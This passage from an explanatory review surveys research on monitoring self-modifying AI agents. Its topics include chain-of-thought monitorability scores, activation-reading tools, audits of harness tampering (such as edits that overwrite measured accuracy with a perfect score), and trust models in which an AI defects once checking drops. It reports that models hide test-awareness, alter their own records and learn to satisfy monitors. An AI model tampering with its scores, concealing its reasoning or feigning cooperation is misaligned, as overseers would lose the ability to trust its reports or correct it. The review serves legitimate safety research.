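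A partner who asks a new version of an agent whether it will keep an agreement may therefore get a sincere answer that doesn't predict what it will do. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead, because a monitor that reads "these people are simulated" may mistake a harmful action for a harmless error. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

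### Measuring the monitorability of reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. To measure how much it reveals, researchers change something that should influence the answer and check whether a monitor can tell. Suppose they add a hint that points to a wrong answer. The model gives that answer 20 percent of the time without the hint and 60 percent of the time with it, so the hint explains at least two thirds of the wrong answers in the second group. The standard calculation, which *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out, is:

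sensitivity = share of these answers that the monitor attributes to the hint / share that the hint explains

with a maximum of 1. If the monitor attributes half of them to the hint, its sensitivity is 0.5 ÷ 0.67 = 0.75.

A monitor could score perfectly on sensitivity by flagging the hint as the cause every time. Researchers therefore also measure specificity, which is how often the monitor correctly doesn't flag the hint when the model saw it but gave another answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) multiplies sensitivity by specificity to get a monitorability score. With a specificity of 0.9, the score in this example is about 0.68.

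This score can overstate a monitor's performance, because nobody knows which answers the hint caused. In 100 runs with the hint, the model gives the suggested answer 60 times and the monitor flags 30 of those. If the hint never steered the model away from that answer, it caused 40 of the 60, and the model would have given the other 20 anyway. All 30 flags may be among the 40, or they may include the other 20 and only ten that the hint caused. The monitor therefore catches between 25 and 75 percent of the answers the hint caused, and the standard formula uses the higher figure. *Learning to Be Monitored* reports scores with both bounds.

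Other tests check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning which method the model used, or whether it secretly carried out a second task. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* warns that researchers often can't establish for certain what the model did in these tests, so they may mark a monitor wrong when it is right. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) instead uses an AI judge to rate how legible the reasoning is (L) and how much of the relevant information it covers (C). The score is √(LC), so reasoning that is very clear (L = 0.9) but leaves out most of what matters (C = 0.4) scores 0.6.

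### How monitorable are current models?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring but warned that it may be fragile. There is now good reason to take that warning seriously, because newer, more capable models may be harder to monitor this way. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

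A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may miss a plan even when the plan is so difficult that the model has to reason in writing to carry it out. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) compares how models answer with and without written reasoning, and scores monitors only on cases where the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer. Monitoring failed in some of these cases.

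*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a model's chain of thought becomes harder to monitor when developers train the model on rewards that don't measure what they want. Feedback on an agent's own work can have the same flaw. For example, an agent might learn from customer ratings to give unnecessary refunds. If it also retrained its model on those ratings, its written reasoning might become less informative.

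*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* shows that training a model to reason more briefly doesn't always make it less monitorable. When it does, further training can restore the lost monitorability, according to *Monitorability Is Trainable*. On 198 difficult science questions, both the average score and the worst score in four attempts improved according to three AI judges. But such judges rate the text, so they could fail to notice that a clear, detailed account is false.

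Models with more control over their reasoning are not necessarily the hardest to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on how well they followed instructions to add something to their written reasoning, change its style or leave something out. The link between this ability and monitorability depended on the instruction and the test.

A monitorability score therefore applies to one version of an agent, and an agent that retrains itself needs a new one. Two proposals would make such changes easier for outsiders to notice. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into a chain of five conditions and asks developers to publish an indicator for each. If several indicators worsen at once, the earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. In Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*,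 companies would report how much step-by-step work their models can do without writing anything down. Independent evaluators would verify the reports by interviewing staff, without seeing the models' designs. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, which matters if AI systems help design their successors long before being released themselves.

### Reading a model's internal activity

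A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't read directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. If the description leaves out too much, the reconstruction is poor, so training pushes the first copy to write more informative descriptions.

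Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A monitor that read only the written reasoning would have missed these cases. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

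In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said that the company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Lindsey explains that the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

How well such a tool works after self-modification probably depends on which part of the agent changed. If the agent only rewrites its notes, the model's weights stay the same, so the tool still works. Retraining may change what the activations mean, so nobody should rely on the tool until it has been tested on the new version. Outsiders usually can't use these tools, because the tools require access to the model itself. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how even the independent investigators of a serious incident at OpenAI had to rely mainly on what the agents had written, some of which the agents had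 altered.

### Audits of self-edits

Changes to an agent's code are easier to read than changes to its weights. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own harness, the software that surrounds the model, runs tasks, scores the results and chooses which version to keep. In one example, a mostly useful edit contains two lines that save a perfect score in place of the agent's measured accuracy. Wang and colleagues call this harness tampering, a term they use both for edits that make an agent look better without improving it and for edits that break rules, such as those about permissions or keeping complete records.

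An agent that edits its own measured error would defeat the validation check that Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose for approving self-modifications, because it can always make that error fall.

Wang and colleagues tested whether AI auditors can find tampering. They took real edits by three self-improving systems and had a model plant pairs of small changes in them. Both changes in a pair were in the same place and seemed to have the same purpose, but only one broke a rule. Claude Opus 5 was the best at judging whether a particular piece of code was tampering, and was right 90.4 percent of the time. Finding the tampering within a whole edit was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol found the most, 86.7 percent, and wrongly flagged 9.3 percent of the harmless changes. The much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent.

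A monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate both matter. A small model trained specially to detect tampering found 83.4 percent of it but also flagged 81.2 percent of the harmless changes, so its warnings were nearly useless.

Wang and colleagues then used Luna to audit published runs of five systems. Luna reported tampering in 18 percent of one system's rounds of change and 30, 63, 74 and 85 percent of the others'. In two systems that ran for 80 to 100 rounds, some of these problems from the first ten rounds were still present in the final best agents, which had an average of 5.2 reported problems each in one system and 3.5 in the other.

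The percentages from real runs are much less certain than the test results, because nobody has verified most of the findings. If a round contained ten harmless edits and Luna wrongly flagged each one independently 6.3 percent of the time, it would report tampering in about 48 percent of clean rounds. The planted changes were meant to be confusing, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, but the highest rates could still be much too high. The audit also ignores intent. A careless change that drops failed tasks from the average counts as tampering, just like a deliberate one, and has the same effect on which version survives.

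### Checks that agents write for themselves

An agent could also monitor its own work and ask for help when something goes wrong. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested this with agents that write a program for a task, improve it over several rounds, and then leave it to run alone. The researchers also told the agents to write checks to detect when the program's assumptions stopped being true. They then changed the environment, for example by altering what an action did or delaying some information, and counted a failure when the program kept less than half of its original score.

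The table shows how many failures raised no alarm when the agent was OpenAI's Codex. The simple rule raises an alarm when the number of successes falls below half the usual average.

| Task | Missed by the agent's own checks | Missed by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 55% | 9% |
| Running a simulated online service | 64% | 8% |
| Compiling a daily report from several apps | 89% | Not available |
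| Craftax, a survival game | 0% | 25% |

The agents could fix most of these problems once someone called them. In the three tasks where the researchers tested this, Codex repaired 161 of 169 failures that had raised no alarm, without being told what had changed. Cao and colleagues think the agents are better at fixing failures than noticing them partly because they keep a new version only if it performs the task better, so nothing rewards them for writing better checks. Over three generations of the online-service program, the share of missed failures fell from 95 to 79 to 64 percent, but most still went unnoticed.

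When Codex was told that only a broken check would call it back, its miss rate fell from 69 to 6 percent in Seaquest and from 95 to 0 percent in the reporting task. Three open-weight models given the same information still missed 84 to 100 percent. So Codex, the strongest agent, could write good checks but didn't do so by default. Similarly, the agents that Shao and colleagues tested rarely looked for malicious code unless told to.

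The exact figures depend on which changes the researchers chose. In Seaquest, for example, five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures. More sensitive checks also raise more false alarms. A general monitor that looked for any unusual statistics missed few failures in three of the tasks, but raised an alarm in more than half of the cases where the program still performed well after a change.

Silent failures matter for cooperation because the parties can't agree on new terms until one of them notices that the old ones have stopped working. For example, a booking program might keep making valid reservations after restaurants change their cancellation rules, breaking its agreement with them every night without triggering an alert.

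### Logs that can replay a change

When an audit finds a bad edit, people need to know what the agent was like before it and what has happened since. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that records everything an agent does in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. Each entry gives the time, what happened, who or what did it, and which earlier entry caused it. The agent's current state is the result of replaying the log from the beginning. Its rules are part of that state, so the log also records changes to them.

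Language models can give different answers to the same request, so a run normally can't be repeated exactly. ActiveGraph stores each answer with a code calculated from the full request, and during a replay it looks up the stored answer instead of calling the model again. It can also start a second branch from any point in the log. Someone could replay the first 149 steps of a 200-step run from storage, then call the model only for the rest, to see what would have happened if the agent had rejected a self-modification at step 150.

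Nakajima demonstrates the log with software that researches three companies. The run made 103 model calls and produced 671 log entries, and two runs gave identical logs because both used stored answers. Nakajima hasn't tested the system on an agent that improves itself, and says only that the design makes that use possible.

Replaying the log can restore an earlier version of an agent, but it can't undo what the agent has done. If a company restored its customer-service agent to a version from before it learned to overpay refunds, the company still wouldn't get the money back. The log also grows without limit, and Nakajima leaves open how it would handle several agents writing to it at once. Someone other than the self-modifying agent would need to control the log, because an agent with enough access could replace the logging software or act without being logged. An entry recording a switch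 to retrained weights would show when the agent's behaviour might have changed, but not how.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

This checking takes time and money. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as checking a partner less often, which lets them measure it separately from cooperation. They extend an approach, also used in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), that treats trust as a shortcut that saves effort in repeated games.

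In their model, an agent must pay a small cost each time it finds out whether its partner cooperated. They compare five strategies:

- always cooperate, without checking;
- always defect, without checking;
- tit-for-tat, which checks in every round;
- trust-based cooperation, which plays tit-for-tat until the partner has built up a lead of three cooperative moves over defections, then cooperates and checks only a quarter of the time, and goes back to tit-for-tat for good if it catches a defection;
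- trust-based defection, which cooperates until it has earned the partner's trust and then always defects.

Each meeting lasts about 50 rounds, and agents tend to copy strategies that earn more. If a check uses up a quarter of the payoff from mutual cooperation, tit-for-tat loses that much in every round, while a trusting agent with a reliable partner loses about 7 percent of that payoff on average.

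In the Prisoner's Dilemma, allowing the two trust-based strategies increased cooperation at every payoff penalty for checking that Perret and colleagues tried, even though one strategy is designed to exploit the other. In the stag hunt, allowing them made little difference when nobody made mistakes, because unconditional cooperators did well and lost no payoff to checking. When agents sometimes defected by accident, trust helped in every type of game because a trusting partner misses some of the mistakes, while tit-for-tat retaliates against every one and can start a long run of retaliation.

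When trusting agents checked their partners only 4 percent of the time instead of 25, cooperation rose in the stag hunt but fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the temptation to defect is strong. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 show why. If an agent has earned its partner's trust after three rounds and has 47 left, it will score 141 points by continuing to cooperate. If it defects from then on, it can expect about 63 points when the partner checks 25 percent of the time, 132 at 4 percent and 148 at 3 percent. Defecting therefore becomes the better choice when the checking rate falls just below 4 percent.

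Perret and colleagues compare trust-based defection to an AI that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. A self-modifying agent can have the same effect without planning to. Its first version cooperates sincerely and earns the partner's trust, and then a successor that would never have earned that trust replaces it. The partner could guard against this by building trust from scratch after every change, but then more frequent changes would mean more checking, even if every change were harmless. With the numbers in the model, the partner would check about 30 percent of rounds if the agent changed every 50 rounds and about 48 percent if it changed every ten.

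The model doesn't include self-modification, and its agents can't regain trust once they lose it. It also treats all agents as equally good at checking each other, but an AI might find it much easier to check a person than the person would to check the AI.

### When staying readable pays

Monitoring supports cooperation by raising the detection probability q, so an agent can benefit from helping its partner monitor it. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, the partner plays grim trigger, and q is 0.05. The agent could then expect about 37.6 from defecting until the partner noticed, compared with 30 from cooperating. A partner who understood this would refuse to cooperate from the start, and both would get 10. If the agent made itself readable enough to raise q to 0.5, defecting would yield only about 17.3. The partner could then safely cooperate, and the agent would get 30 instead of 10.

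An agent that expects to need its partners has the same incentive when it modifies itself, so it will prefer a successor they can read, just as agents with visible preferences can sustain cooperation that hidden preferences would prevent. *Do AI models want to be monitored* aims to measure something close to this in current models, namely whether they are willing to make themselves monitorable and stay that way while they work. UK AISI's findings suggest that such tests should rely on models' behaviour, since their answers to questions may not match it.

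Keeping a model readable can also take more computing power. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that developers can often replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which is just as capable and easier to monitor but uses more computing power overall. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains up to 2 points a round from being readable if nobody would cooperate with it otherwise, but only 1 if half of its partners would cooperate anyway, and at most 0.5 if it can earn 2.5 by working alone. An agent that becomes more independent therefore has less reason to stay readable, even though its partners have more reason to watch it.

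An agent may also reveal only what makes it look good. If a partner knows that an agent has done ten jobs but sees records of only seven, the partner can assume the worst about the other three, so an agent with a good record will show all ten. If the partner doesn't know how many jobs there were, seven good records are weak evidence. A numbered log that the agent can't edit helps because it makes gaps visible. Companies also choose what to disclose. Anthropic has proposed publishing regular measurements of how well it oversees its agents, and plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Outside evaluation would be more convincing than figures the company selected itself, provided that the evaluators could also report what they weren't allowed to publish.

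The hardest problem is that an agent can learn to look cooperative. If developers reward reasoning that satisfies a monitor, the model may learn to include that reasoning and leave out the rest. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists this pressure among the known threats, along with cases where a model's reasoning accidentally affects its grade. Developers can reduce the pressure by not basing the agent's rewards on the reasoning that monitors read. But an agent that keeps notes on its work can learn the same behavior without such rewards, by recording which explanations satisfied its partners and which led to more questions.
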